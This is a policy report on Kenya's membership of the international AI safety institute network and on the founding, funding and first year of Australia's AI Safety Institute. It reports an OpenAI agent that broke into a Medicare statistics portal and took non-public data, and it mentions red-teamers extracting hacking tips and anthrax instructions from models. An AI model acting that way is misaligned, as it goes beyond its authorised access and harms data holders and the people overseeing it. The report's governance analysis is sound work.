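No government seems to have said publicly why Kenya became a member. Neither signing the Statement nor having an institute can have been the test. A plausible guess is that the hosts thought of Kenya because Philip Thigo, its special envoy on technology, was already well known to diplomats who worked on AI. *Kenya joins global elite shaping artificial intelligence rules* (Orwongo, 2026) reports that he had sat on the UN Secretary-General's advisory board on AI since 2023. The Standard's *Kenya's tech envoy named to 2025 Apolitical global AI leaders list* credits him with a key role in the UN's first resolution on AI.

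Thigo represented Kenya at the launch in San Francisco. KBC's *Kenya Joins Inaugural International AI Safety Network in San Francisco* reported him as saying that the network would share knowledge and "avoid fragmented governance that could hold back innovation". The U.S. Department of Commerce hoped to "avoid a patchwork of global governance that could hamper innovation". Thigo may well have agreed with his hosts, but they gave this reason first. He came closer to a Kenyan interest in the plenary session, where he said that shared approaches to safety should make the benefits of innovation "accessible to all nations", according to Mabonga, in *Ambassador Thigo Leads Kenya’s Participation in Historic AI Safety Network Launch*. He does not mention a particular risk that Kenya wanted to test for, or a plan to found an institute, in either report.

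### Is there a Kenyan institute?

The reports on the network's joint tests credit their Kiswahili sections to "Kenya AISI". *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a real institute, and says it has a permanent evaluation team and a mandate lasting several years, but no publicly documented computing power of its own.

However, no founding act, staff number or budget for it seems to be public. The best available evidence of a lasting team is that the same four Kenyans contributed to both joint tests in which Kenya had a recorded role. Those tests were only five months apart, so this is only weak evidence that the team is permanent.

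The network admits "government mandated offices" as well as institutes, so Kenya needed only an office. This is most likely the Office of the Special Envoy on Technology, since Thigo took the seat and still speaks for Kenya on AI safety. Most of his publicly known work is diplomacy. For example, *Kenya courts global AI firms in push to accelerate digital transformation* (Lusige, 2026) reports that he met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, in Silicon Valley in July 2026 to discuss using frontier AI in public services. "Kenya AISI" is therefore probably a handful of specialists attached to a diplomat's office, which is enough for membership but smaller than the name suggests.

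### A strategy, a university centre and a cabinet committee

Kenya has built several institutions for AI since it joined, and none of them appears to evaluate models.

The first was a national strategy, the Government of Kenya's *Kenya Artificial Intelligence Strategy 2025-2030* (2025), which came out four months after the San Francisco meeting. Its main aim is economic. Kenya wants to go from being only a consumer of AI to being a net exporter of its own products, according to Thiga (2026), in *Shaping the national discourse on artificial intelligence*. The strategy has three pillars: digital infrastructure, data, and research and innovation. Safety comes under governance, one of four "enablers" that support the pillars, and the OECD summary lists risk and safety among the strategy's governance aims.

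The strategy favours light regulation at first and a law later, as AI matures in Kenya. By mid-2026 there was a draft policy on AI and other emerging technologies, and an AI bill, according to *The Standing Cabinet Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, a commentary from CIPIT, a law and technology centre at Strathmore University in Nairobi. The draft policy would create a steering committee, a statutory council, a secretariat in the ministry and several working groups. These bodies would all coordinate other people's work, so the council could ask for a model to be tested, but somebody else would have to test it.

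The second institution is a centre that Thigo established at Jomo Kenyatta University of Agriculture and Technology in December 2025. The university calls it Kenya's national AI hub. The centre plans to teach, do research, support policymaking and work with industry, but the university's account doesn't mention evaluating models. It could still become useful for evaluation. In July 2026 its director, Muliaro Wafula, signed it up to a UN-supported network of AI centres on behalf of both the university and Thigo's office. The network's plans include shared computing power, which Kenya's evaluators lack.

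The third is a standing cabinet committee, which President William Ruto's government created on 30 June 2026 to steer the strategy and coordinate AI policy across ministries. CIPIT thinks the committee could help, because the strategy had identified fragmented and uncoordinated work on AI as a weakness. The committee could decide which office is responsible for testing AI and fund that work, but its published mandate is mostly about growth, jobs, public services and regional leadership.

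### What Kenya contributed to the joint tests

The network ran a pilot test in time for its launch. The report names only the three institutes that led the pilot, so whether Kenya took part is unknown. The model tested performed much better in English than in Swahili or Yoruba, but no African institution had a documented role in that analysis.

In the second exercise, in February 2025, Singapore tested two AI models in ten languages, and the Kenyan team handled Kiswahili (Swahili). The team read the models' answers, judged whether each was acceptable and whether the model had refused, and compared its verdicts with those of another AI model used as an automated judge. Where the verdicts differed, the team recorded why. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that in Kiswahili and several other languages, the models sometimes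 began with a warning but then gave part of the harmful instructions. Somebody who reads the language has to check such answers, because the warning makes them look safe.

The Kiswahili results for the two models differed by up to 31 percentage points, according to Adan and colleagues. The report keeps the models' results anonymous because its purpose was to improve testing methods rather than to rate products, so a Kenyan ministry choosing between the two could not use it to learn which was safer. Kenya's work therefore helped the network more directly than it helped AI buyers in Kenya.

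Kenya did more in the third exercise, in July 2025, which tested AI agents (models that can use tools such as email to carry out a task). The four-person Kenyan team wrote ten of the 79 fraud tasks, including some on phishing and impersonation, and the simulated tools an agent would need to attempt those ten. *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that these were the only tasks written for the exercise. The rest came from existing public datasets.

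The team also translated tasks into Kiswahili, marked the results and helped analyse the cybersecurity tests. Automated scores can't yet replace marking by people who speak Telugu, Hindi or Kiswahili. The automated judges disagreed with human reviewers on 15% to 41% of tasks, depending on the judge, and in most risk categories they disagreed most in those three languages.

### Is this extraction?

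None of the reports records Kenya running a model itself. Singapore ran Kenya's fraud tasks on its own platform and scored them with its own instruments. Adan and colleagues call this "extractive collaboration", meaning that African participants supply labour, data or a limited part of the design, while others control the computers and the rules. They conclude that Kenya gained some say over the content of the tests but very little independence.

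The label seems too harsh. The Kenyan contributors are credited co-authors of both reports, and Canada, a rich country, has no recorded model runs in any of the three exercises either. Adan and colleagues accept that Canada, and possibly Kenya, may have specialised by agreement. They also found no documented right for Kenya to repeat the multilingual test. But Vij and colleagues say that the test's datasets and metrics are publicly available in Moonshot, Singapore's open-source testing toolkit, so anyone with suitable computers can repeat it without permission.

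Those computers need not be very expensive. Adan and colleagues describe a Ugandan organisation, Sunbird AI, that used a grant to pay for about 20 hours on high-end processors for a speech recognition study. South African universities tested models on their own machines and rented cloud services without outside funding. So Kenya could probably afford at least small tests, and if it hasn't run any, the reason is more likely to be its priorities than a lack of money. It may also have run tests that nobody wrote up.

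### Standing or access?

Kenya has an interest in being seen in groups like this. Orwongo describes Kenya's strategy as working through multilateral forums, where smaller countries have more influence than when they negotiate alone with a great power. In December 2025, for example, Kenya led countries at the UN Environment Assembly to adopt a resolution on AI and the environment, though Saudi Arabia, Russia and the United Arab Emirates forced the removal of references to AI's use of water and energy. The network gives Kenya an even better chance of influence because it has only ten members.

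The Kenyan press has treated membership as an honour. KBC, the public broadcaster, called the members "a prestigious group of nations", and The Standard lists membership among Thigo's achievements. Membership may also lead to other honours for Kenya. In September 2026 Kenya was working with Australia, Britain and other countries on a declaration about AI safety, according to Capital FM's *Kenya to lead African AI safety initiative* (2026). Ruto and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, had already discussed AI safety, including the safety of children, at a summit in Nairobi. The government described the work as part of an effort to put Kenya at the centre of global conversations about AI.

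The seat can still help Kenya build expertise. Brookings' *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* lists skilled researchers, testing platforms and experience of attacking models to find their weaknesses among the capacities that African countries need to build. Kenya had few people who could design a test for AI agents, so it could learn more than Britain, which already had such people, from the same annotation guide or discussion of how to score a half-refused request. Its team went from marking answers in February 2025 to writing its own tasks by July, which is good evidence that it was learning on the job.

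There is less evidence that Kenya has used what it learned. It seems to have published no evaluation of its own since then. The network is partly responsible, because Adan and colleagues found no joint exercise published after the third. But others tested AI in African languages without the network. GSMA's *African Trust & Safety LLM Benchmark* describes a competition in which 320 people submitted more than 42,000 attacks on AI models. The organisers checked the attacks and kept 4,216 reproducible tests. GSMA, which represents mobile phone companies, had therefore helped to produce the kind of resource one might expect from an African safety institute.

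The wish for standing explains why Kenya joined better than access to other countries' methods does. Kenya took its seat before it had a strategy or any visible capacity to test AI, and its representative was a diplomat. Access to those methods accounts for more of what it has gained since. Kenya could get both benefits without copying the British institute, which may be why it never announced an institute of its own.

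### What the other founders gained

The other founders gained some standing too. In their mission statement, they promise to include countries "at all levels of development", and Kenya, a lower-middle-income country, was the only member that made this promise look credible. Its presence also helped the United States, which didn't want a patchwork of rules, present the network as more than a group of rich allies. The founders gave up little in return, since Kenya took only one seat and the network has no power to bind anyone.

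The founders also gained Kiswahili speakers, but that can't have been essential. The network tested models in Telugu and Hindi without an Indian member, so it could presumably have hired Kiswahili speakers too. It is harder to argue that the founders could have bought Kenya's fraud tasks, because somebody first had to think that the existing datasets were missing something.

### Who pays for Kenyan research?

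Most of the money for AI research in Kenya comes from foreign governments and multinational companies, according to Thiga. He names a British-Kenyan fund, Google, and Canada's International Development Research Centre among the main sources. The Kenyan government's National Research Fund called for AI proposals in 2025, but the call was about cultural heritage. The AI institute launched by a Nairobi think tank also builds on Canadian, British and Swedish aid, according to ACTS's *Africa Marks a Historic Step towards Ethical AI Development*.

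Dependence on grants makes standing in the network more valuable to Kenya. Britain and Canada are both members and both fund research, and they can more easily fund a country that already works with their institutes than one they don't know. Kenya may therefore have a practical reason for wanting to belong. Dependence on grants also strengthens the argument for access, because a government that can't pay for its own testing programme gains more from a free place in another country's. But it makes these gains fragile, because if a grant ends and the four people who know how to run a joint test find other work, Kenya will still be a member but will have little to contribute.

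Foreign funding doesn't necessarily give the funder control over an evaluator's results. Adan and colleagues treat an evaluator with a philanthropic grant as being in control of its resources for as long as the grant lasts, because the donor can't withdraw them at will. But a company that provides free use of its models can end that access at any time. *Kenya Signs Responsible AI Declaration With Anthropic* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that Kenya signed a declaration with Anthropic on responsible AI and research in September 2026, days after the company named Kenya in a threat report. If Kenya's evaluators ever rely on Anthropic for access to its models, they will have to consider whether a harsh finding could lead the company to withdraw it.

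## Why did Australia announce its institute eighteen months after Seoul?

Like Kenya, Australia spent its first year in the network without an institute. The government announced one on 25 November 2025, eighteen months after Australia signed the Seoul Statement. The timing probably owes more to domestic politics than to the promise ministers said they were keeping. The government had put aside its plans for an AI law and was a week away from publishing a national AI plan that had to include something on safety.

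### Guardrails before an institute

In 2024 Australian ministers were more interested in regulating AI than in testing it. Ed Husic, then industry minister, proposed mandatory guardrails for high-risk uses of AI, according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. The guardrails would have placed legal duties on companies whose systems could do serious harm. The news site Startup Daily reported that a temporary expert group began advising on the options early that year.

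Husic also planned a permanent advisory body of people from universities, industry and civil society to give the government independent advice. The budget set aside A$21.6 million for this body and the National AI Centre, a government office that helps businesses adopt AI. Neither was meant to test models. When Australia joined the network in November 2024, the most relevant work it could cite was research on AI-generated content by CSIRO, the national science agency.

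Labor won the May 2025 election, but Husic lost his post to Tim Ayres. The re-elected government received advice to pause work on the guardrails and, Information Age reported, dropped its plans for a dedicated AI Act.

The government then abandoned the advisory body too. By then officials had spent 15 months and nearly A$200,000 reducing almost 300 applicants to a shortlist of 12. When Jane Hume, an opposition senator, asked about this, the industry department replied that it would rely on existing mechanisms, "targeted consultations" and the new institute, according to Startup Daily.

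The institute is an odd replacement for that body. An institute inside a ministry can test models, which a panel of outsiders can't, but it has less freedom to criticize the minister or raise things that public servants would rather not. The department's answer suggests that the institute was partly filling a gap left by plans the government had cancelled.

### Who wanted an institute?

Researchers, industry groups and some politicians had campaigned for an institute for years, according to Information Age. They included the Business Council of Australia, the Australian Academy of Technological Sciences and Engineering, and Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, who had said that Australia "desperately" needed one. The demand was domestic, but the campaigners were asking for a kind of body that Britain and the United States had invented, and they used its name.

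Some supporters of an institute complained that Australia was the only Seoul signatory without one. That was wrong, because Germany, another signatory, didn't decide to found one until June 2026. But although the Seoul text required nothing, campaigners could use it to accuse the Australian government of breaking its word as well as neglecting a risk.

The Australian Council of Trade Unions also welcomed the announcement, calling the institute "an important first step". The main business lobby and the unions rarely want the same thing from AI policy. Both could support the institute because, without powers, it would place almost no burden on companies, while the unions could hope that stricter measures would follow. Ministers would have had to disappoint one side if they had proposed a law instead.

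Michael Noetel, a researcher at the University of Queensland, wanted a leader with "credibility in Silicon Valley" who would focus on frontier AI, since other parts of government already handled current risks and encouraged people to use AI. Alexander Saeri, a researcher at the same university and MIT, said the institute would need computing power to test frontier systems and money to attract talent.

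### A promise and a moving target

Ayres announced the institute in Canberra with Andrew Charlton, the assistant minister for science and technology. They gave two main justifications, which Ayres published in a transcript, *Doorstop on funding an AI Safety Institute* (2025).

Charlton gave the first reason when he said that Australia had "committed to establish an AI Safety Institute" in Seoul and was now "delivering on that commitment". Ayres also called it a commitment that Australia had signed up to. However, neither text that the leaders adopted in Seoul required anyone to found an institute.

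Officials were more careful in a brief to ministers dated the day before the announcement, writing that the announcement would reaffirm Australia's commitment "to collaborate with international partners on AI safety". The Department of Industry, Science and Resources released the brief under freedom of information law, among the papers in *Establishing the Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2026). Australia's AI Safety Institute likewise describes the Seoul Declaration on its *About us* page as confirming a commitment to advance the science of AI safety. Australia could have kept either commitment by paying CSIRO to do more research.

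The ministers may also have had another promise in mind. Startup Daily's *The Australian government is launching an AI safety institute* (2025) reported that the institute fulfilled a promise Labor had made before the election. That could mean the Seoul commitment, which also predated the election, or a promise to Australian voters. Either way, calling the institute an old commitment was convenient for a government that had just changed its mind about regulation.

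The second justification was that technology changes faster than law. Charlton said that any rules the government made that day would "unquestionably be out of date" in six or twelve months, while an institute could keep learning. This is a good argument against some rules. For example, a law that defines a dangerous model by the computing power used to train it will not cover all dangerous models once developers learn to train them with less.

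Charlton's point supports having a testing body, but it is a poor argument against new rules in general. A duty to tell the government promptly when an AI system breaks into somebody's computers would not be out of date in a year. The government also relied on older laws that don't depend on a particular technology. In *Establishment of Australian AI Safety Institute*, Ayres and Charlton (2025) praised Australia's "strong, adaptive laws" on consumer rights, online safety and competition.

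Alex Hawke, the opposition's industry spokesman, complained of "mixed messages" from the government and said the announcement didn't make up for "Labor's dithering". His example was Husic, who was still publicly calling for an AI Act. This is a weak example, because former ministers often disagree with their successors.

Hawke could have found a better one in the announcement itself. Ayres and Charlton promised that the institute would have the "capability to ensure AI companies are compliant with Australian law". In February 2026 the department told Charlton that the institute was "not a compliance or enforcement body" and had no statutory powers. Both statements can be true if the institute only gives evidence to the regulators who enforce the law, but most people who read the announcement would have expected it to do more than that.

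### A branch with four teams

The institute is a branch of the industry department's Technology and Digital Policy Division. Its goals are to test new AI models and applications, to help regulators and agencies respond to risks and harms, and to shape the development and international governance of AI in Australia's interests.

The Department of Industry, Science and Resources planned four teams:

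- the Emerging AI Risks team looks for new dangers and tracks harms that AI has already caused;
- the Technical AI Safety Evaluation team tests advanced systems and does related research;
- the AI Risk Advisory team advises agencies and regulators on good practice, and deals with outside experts and the intelligence agencies;
- the AI Regulatory Engagement team handles requests from other public bodies and checks what they have done about the risks they know of.

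Only one of the four tests models, so the Australian design puts more weight than the British one on helping the rest of government.

This suits the way Australia regulates AI. Separate laws cover privacy, consumer protection, online safety, workers' rights and discrimination, and the bodies that enforce them will all encounter AI systems they may not be able to test. If a regulator suspected that a company's chatbot was misleading customers about refunds, the engagement team would take the request, the technical team would test the chatbot, and the advisory team might suggest a remedy. The regulator would then decide whether to act.

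Checking what other bodies have done about a risk is a sensible addition, because warnings often get lost between agencies. But the institute can't order an agency to act, so it can only remind the agency or tell a minister that nothing has happened.

The arrangements for publishing findings are more questionable. The institute's findings reach businesses and the public mainly through the National AI Centre. The centre already has the contacts, so this avoids duplication. But its main job is to help businesses adopt AI, which gives it a reason to soften bad news about a popular product. The institute can publish some research itself, as Ayres and Charlton promised, so the centre doesn't fully control what the public learns.

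In an interview about the new institute, Ayres said it would be "in the heart of government here in Canberra". Being inside a ministry should help it get officials' attention. But the minister responsible for it also wants AI companies to invest in Australia, a conflict similar to the one between INESIA's two supervising departments in France.

### A$29.8 million over four years

Ayres said at the announcement that the institute would be "funded to do its job properly", but left the figure to the mid-year budget update. The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *2025-26 MYEFO Measures*, a table prepared for the Senate, gives it as A$29.8 million over four years from 2025–26, an average of about A$7.5 million a year, and A$7.9 million a year from 2029–30. The Australian financial year ends in June, so the first of the four years was nearly half over when the government announced the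 institute.

The same budget update gave the Boyer paper mill A$24 million over three years, slightly more per year than the institute gets. Dudley-Nicholson reported in *AI on a budget*, for the news agency AAP, that a Senate committee heard similar bodies abroad had far more money. Ayres replied that the institute would have similar features to its peers and could address the risks.

Australia's budget is far smaller than the £100 million that Britain's institute started with. But if the Australian branch keeps most of its money, it can afford more staff of its own than the Canadian government's office and laboratories, which together had about C$4.6 million a year.

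Kate Chaney (2026), an independent member of parliament, argued in *Supercharging our AI Safety Institute now could make all the difference* that A$100 million a year, 13 times what the institute gets, could help make Australia a world leader in AI safety, governance and standards. She pointed out that this would be a minor expense in a federal budget of A$735 billion. It would be about 0.014% of the budget, but nearly any single programme looks small by that comparison. More money would certainly buy computing power and better salaries, but it would be less useful for frontier testing if companies still refused to hand over their unreleased models.

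The permanence of the funding is more significant than the amount. The Australian institute will continue to get A$7.9 million a year unless a later government cuts it, and none of the other later institutes is known to have been promised indefinite funding. Ministers could have funded it for two years and left the rest to their successors, so they probably wanted more than something to announce.

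### The first year

Ayres expected the institute to be running "early in 2026". His department planned to have in-house testing of frontier models ready by 30 April, and in February it still expected the institute to start operating that month. But on 25 May, the Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) described the institute as "currently being established". The institute seems to have opened gradually. The delay was small for a public body that had to buy secure computers and hire specialists, especially compared with India's.

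In July Charlton spoke about the institute at the AI Safety Forum in Sydney. He called it "a national testing capability" and warned that powerful models were already "cheating, deceiving, going their own way". In *Australia's government has woken up to the risks of AI*, Weatherall (2026) described the speech as the most detailed public account of the institute's work so far, but thought the government should be more ambitious.

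The institute's leadership doesn't match what Noetel had asked for. The department planned to recruit an executive at the lowest of the public service's three senior grades, the usual rank for a branch head, and in mid-2026 the institute's website didn't name a head. A good public servant may be right for the work with regulators, but someone of that rank, whom few people outside Canberra would recognize, will find it harder to persuade an American company to share an unreleased model.

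The government did reach an agreement with one such company, Anthropic. Ayres and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed a memorandum on 1 April 2026. According to GovTech Review's *Federal government and Anthropic sign MOU for AI safety research* (2026), Anthropic said it would share what it learned about its models' capabilities and risks, and take part in joint safety and security evaluations. It already had similar arrangements with the American, British and Japanese institutes.

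The Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Memorandum of understanding between the Australian Government and Anthropic* (2026) mentions the institute in only one item, on "technical exchanges and collaborations". Most of the other items concern the economy, including energy supply, data centres, startups and skills. The memorandum doesn't mention access to unreleased models or a duty to report incidents, and it "is not intended to have legal effect". The institute's website refers to memorandums with "frontier AI labs", so Anthropic is probably not the only company to have signed one.

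Australia also signed an agreement with Britain in May 2026, under which the two countries' institutes are to share information about new AI capabilities and risks and the best ways to test AI systems. Like Canada, Australia decided to found an institute before it arranged to learn from the British.

The institute seems to have published no evaluation of its own by mid-2026. Its website lists the network's joint testing exercises, but Australia contributed to those before it had an institute. The site also mentions research on how advanced systems behave when several interact, but gives no results. This is little to show, but the institute had only just hired its technical staff.

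### The Medicare portal incident

The institute soon had to deal with an incident involving a model it could not have tested. On 19 June 2026, an OpenAI agent that the company was using internally was researching medical spending when it got into an online portal for statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI later said it had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records or personal information.

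Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what happened next from emails and text messages that the government tabled in parliament. OpenAI had documented the incident internally by 12 August. On 10 September it emailed an address that Services Australia, which runs Medicare, uses for security tips from the public. Staff noticed the email the next day and confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September. The AI Safety Institute and the prime minister's office did not learn of the incident until nine days after OpenAI sent the email.

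The institute heard of the breach about 92 days after it happened. OpenAI was responsible for the first 83 days, partly because it took weeks to discover what its agent had done, and the Australian government was responsible for the other nine. Cybersecurity staff at Services Australia reasonably treated the email as a report of a website weakness, the kind they usually get. They would have thought of telling the institute only if they had seen it as a report about an AI model's behaviour.

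On 24 September the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) published the *Terms of Reference* for a rapid review of the government's preparedness. Under these terms, the review was to work with the institute, Services Australia, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian Signals Directorate, the country's electronic intelligence agency. So ministers treated the institute as a body whose advice they needed, although it was only a few months old.

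The reviewers found OpenAI's disclosure inadequate in both timing and manner. They also found fault with the government. PM&C's *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* concludes that procedures for handling cyber incidents work well against malicious hackers but were not designed for an event like this one. Officials were slow to consider the incident's policy implications because they were unsure whether it was a new kind of incident.

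The review made 18 recommendations. The first is to strengthen ties with frontier developers, for instance through secondments and staff exchanges. The second is to keep encouraging these companies to do research, training and safety work in Australia, because this would give the government more leverage over them. The third is to consider making companies report AI safety incidents within a fixed time. These incidents would include "misaligned behaviour", in which a model acts against its developer's intentions.

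Criminal liability usually depends on what a person did and intended, so if an agent breaks into a computer without being told to, there may be nobody to charge. The reviewers also recommended a "failure to prevent" offence for a company whose model does harm after the company failed to take reasonable steps to stop it.

The government said it had accepted all 18 recommendations and begun to carry them out, but several are only to "consider" or "explore" something, which limits what it has committed to.

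### A regulator, with the institute as its tester

On 10 November 2026, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese proposed an AI safety regulator. It would enforce new legal standards for every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) reports that companies would have to keep models secure throughout development and use, manage serious risks, and quickly notify the government of incidents. The plan also includes third-party model evaluations and regular disclosures about companies' safety frameworks, according to White's *Australia rolls out new AI regulator, frontier model security obligations*. The government expects to introduce the legislation in 2027.

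Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the institute would carry out independent safety assessments of models, while the regulator could impose "significant penalties" on companies that refused these assessments, broke their security obligations or were slow to report incidents. The institute would supply the technical evidence, but it would remain in the industry department and still have no enforcement powers.

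This would largely solve the access problem that weakens voluntary institutes, because a company that refused access could lose money. The government hasn't yet said how large the penalties would be, and a company could decide that the Australian market wasn't worth the trouble. Leaving would be more expensive if Australia followed the review's advice to attract more of the companies' work.

The proposal could also make companies less open with the institute, which is why interest groups in Germany wanted their institute kept separate from the regulators. If an Australian tester finds a problem, the company could be fined, so its lawyers may advise engineers to answer only the questions they are asked. But voluntary cooperation hadn't worked very well either. OpenAI took almost a month to tell anyone in the Australian government about an incident it had already documented.

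A more serious worry is whether the institute can do the job. It has one technical team and a budget that ministers set when its work was purely advisory. Prins Ralston, chief executive of the Australian Computer Society, asked of the government's plan, "Where are those people?" Tests used to support a penalty also have to be more rigorous than tests used for a briefing note, because the company may challenge them in court.

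The proposal is also somewhat at odds with Charlton's argument the previous year that any rules would soon be out of date. The government can defend both positions because most of the new duties, such as keeping models secure and reporting incidents, should stay relevant. But it could have proposed the same duties in November 2025. The breach wasn't the only reason for the change, since Australian AI standards were already in development in September, according to the review's terms of reference.

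Albanese exaggerated when he called Australia "the first mover in this space", because the EU's AI Office already enforces duties on the developers of the most powerful general-purpose models.

### Why November 2025?

Domestic politics explains the date best. The National AI Plan, due on 2 December, was going to set out the government's position on regulation, and in the brief of 24 November officials called the institute "a key element of Australia's regulatory approach to AI". With the guardrails and the advisory body gone, ministers would have had little new to offer on safety without an institute. The announcement also fell in Australia's National AI Week, on the same day as an industry event about AI at the National Press Club.

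This doesn't prove that the government created the institute to console people who had wanted a law. A government can have both an institute and a law, as Australia now proposes to. Another domestic explanation is that a new minister may have needed six months to prepare a policy his predecessor had left undone.

The Seoul promise helps explain why Australia chose to create an institute, but it explains the November 2025 date less well because the Seoul texts set no deadline. The network was to meet in San Diego on 4 and 5 December, and officials planned to tell partners about the institute there. That may have been a further reason to hurry, but Australia could have waited until January without breaking any commitment.

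The institute's name is better evidence that Seoul mattered. By then Britain and the United States had removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, and the network was about to do the same. A government trying to keep up with the leaders would probably have chosen another word. Australia used "safety", which was the current term when it signed and the one campaigners had been using.

There is little sign that Australia waited in order to learn from others, though doing so could have been sensible, since the British institute had two years of work to study by late 2025. Ayres said officials had worked on Australia's institute "over the course of the last few months", not since Seoul, and they still had to define its scope, objectives and performance measures after the announcement. The Australian institute's most distinctive feature, close work with regulators, follows from Australian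 law rather than from anything that had gone wrong in London or Washington.

The evidence that officials learned from foreign institutes, however, is weaker than the evidence on timing. The department blacked out parts of the briefs because they contained cabinet material or internal deliberations, and any comparison of foreign institutes would have been in those parts. A fuller release could show that officials studied the British institute closely before they designed their own. It would be less likely to change the explanation of the date, because they could have studied it at any time in the eighteen months.

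## What could the later entrants have learned, and which features did they copy?

The early institutes produced most of their public evidence between Canada's budget of April 2024 and Australia's announcement of November 2025. France and India made their announcements in January 2025.

### What each government could have seen

In April 2024 the British institute was five months old and had mainly shown that a government could hire AI researchers. The British technology ministry had one in June 2023. By May 2024 the institute had more than 30, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our fourth progress report* (2024). It had also listed the tests it was developing and tried them on one frontier model before its release, but it had published no results.

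The British institute published much more within weeks of the Canadian budget. In May it released Inspect, free software for running evaluations. A tester supplies the questions and a way of scoring the answers, and Inspect puts the questions to the model and records the results. A small institute could therefore spend its money on designing good tests rather than building software to run them. The British institute also published its first results from testing models already on the market, and found that even basic tricks got past their safeguards.

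The main British problem, getting access to models before their release, became public in the same month. *Safety first?* (2024), from the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, said that three of the four major developers had failed to give the British safety institute the access it wanted before releasing their latest models. The safety institute wrote of "real engagement" from the companies. Both accounts could be true, but an official who read them would have learned not to rely on promises made at a summit.

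The American institute had more success in August 2024, when OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let it assess their models. It had about a dozen staff and US$10 million a year, according to *Understanding the First Wave of AI Safety Institutes* (Araujo, Fort and Guest, 2024), a study from the think tank Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. So an institute didn't need a large budget to get access, but it may have needed to be part of the American government. *Understanding the First Wave* suggests that companies cooperate with government bodies partly because they fear tougher enforcement if they refuse. The American government can threaten American companies with tougher enforcement far more credibly than Kenya's government can.

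The British and American institutes then jointly tested models from Anthropic and OpenAI before release, including OpenAI's o1, according to the personal blog hey.paris. They published their first joint report on 19 November 2024, a week after Canada launched its institute, and their report on o1 in December. French and Indian officials therefore had two published examples of pre-release tests by January 2025.

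They couldn't have known that two weeks later, on 14 February 2025, the British institute would replace "safety" with "security" in its name. It would also stop focusing on bias or freedom of speech, according to *UK AI Security Institute established*, a notice from the trade body ADS. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, called the changes "the logical next step". Fortune (2025) noted that his message closely resembled that of the American vice president, JD Vance, who had told the Paris summit that week that he hadn't come to talk about AI safety. The American institute also dropped "safety" from its name later that year.

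Australia was the only later entrant to announce an institute after these changes. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, a 2026 assessment of AI governance, describes the British institute as vulnerable because it has no basis in legislation and ministers changed its scope for political reasons. It also points out that Inspect would survive such changes, because anyone can keep using it. More reassuringly, both institutes had outlasted the governments that founded them. Australia promised its institute permanent funding but made it a branch of a department, a form that a later minister can easily change.

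### A working institute is not proof of lower risk

The British institute has become good at finding dangers in AI models. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), a reprinted New York Times article, reports that the institute had found major safety gaps in every leading model it tested. The institute was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos for safety testing, and it released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model.

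This proves that a state can build a capable testing organisation. Showing that the organisation reduces risk would require evidence that companies fix the flaws it finds, that the fixes last, and that the companies wouldn't have made them anyway.

Xander Davies, who leads the British team that attacks models, told the newspaper that companies try to fix what his team finds and report back. The safeguards also seem to have become harder to break. Basic tricks were enough in 2024, but in 2026 the team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. It had to send another system thousands of automated prompts to get instructions for making anthrax. But companies also have their own safety teams, so nobody can say how much of the improvement is due to the institute. Newer models can also do more harm when their safeguards fail.

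The Ada Lovelace Institute had already given reasons in 2024 to be cautious about testing. A developer can train a model on the test questions, so a good score may reflect memorisation. Small changes to a product can undo its safety features, so a good result for one version may not apply to the version people use. Safety also depends on the setting, since a slightly wrong answer may be harmless in a writing tool but dangerous in a clinic. Testing can still find problems, but a government that copied the British institute was adopting a method whose effect on safety nobody had measured.

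Recent comparisons of countries don't show whether any AI system became safer. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) judges a country's capacity for AI safety research partly by whether it has a national institution or programme, has set money aside, has published a risk report, and takes part in international research or joint evaluations. These are reasonable measures of capacity, but they could encourage governments to copy one another, because a government can meet some of them by setting up an institute and joining other countries' tests.

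### Advice for newcomers

Three think tanks compared the institutes in September and October 2024, after Canada had decided to found an institute but before every other announcement.

Araujo and colleagues grouped Britain, the United States and Japan as a "first wave". Each had a technical government body that focused on the safety of advanced AI and had no regulatory powers. These bodies worked on research, standards and cooperation, and evaluations were central to all three activities. Araujo and colleagues favoured keeping such bodies small and expert, without responsibility for all government work on AI. They also thought most countries should keep them out of regulation, because regulating would bring more bureaucracy and political trouble.

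The Centre for Future Generations' *The global AI safety institute network, explained* emphasised talent, speed and flexibility. The British institute had published a progress report within 81 days, while the EU's AI Office still had no head for its safety unit after 104. New bodies seemed to move faster than existing ones given new duties, but Singapore was an exception. It had adapted an existing centre and had already attacked a frontier model to find its weaknesses.

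Some AI companies also told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. This is anecdotal, but it suggests that a new institute should hire good testers before it asks companies for access. The think tank cautioned that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about which kind of institute worked best.

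CSIS recommended that members specialise, with the more mature institutes taking on more of the network's work and members such as Kenya and Australia contributing in narrower ways. Microsoft paid for the CSIS study and has an obvious interest in avoiding ten versions of the same test, but the advice is still sensible for a government with little money.

The Ada Lovelace Institute disagreed with Araujo and colleagues about what powers a safety institute should have. It wanted the British institute to work closely with the regulators of particular industries and to have legal powers to demand access to models and block dangerous releases. It warned that running such a system well could cost more than £100 million a year. A government that had read all this advice could therefore have justified either a small advisory body or the technical arm of a powerful regulator.

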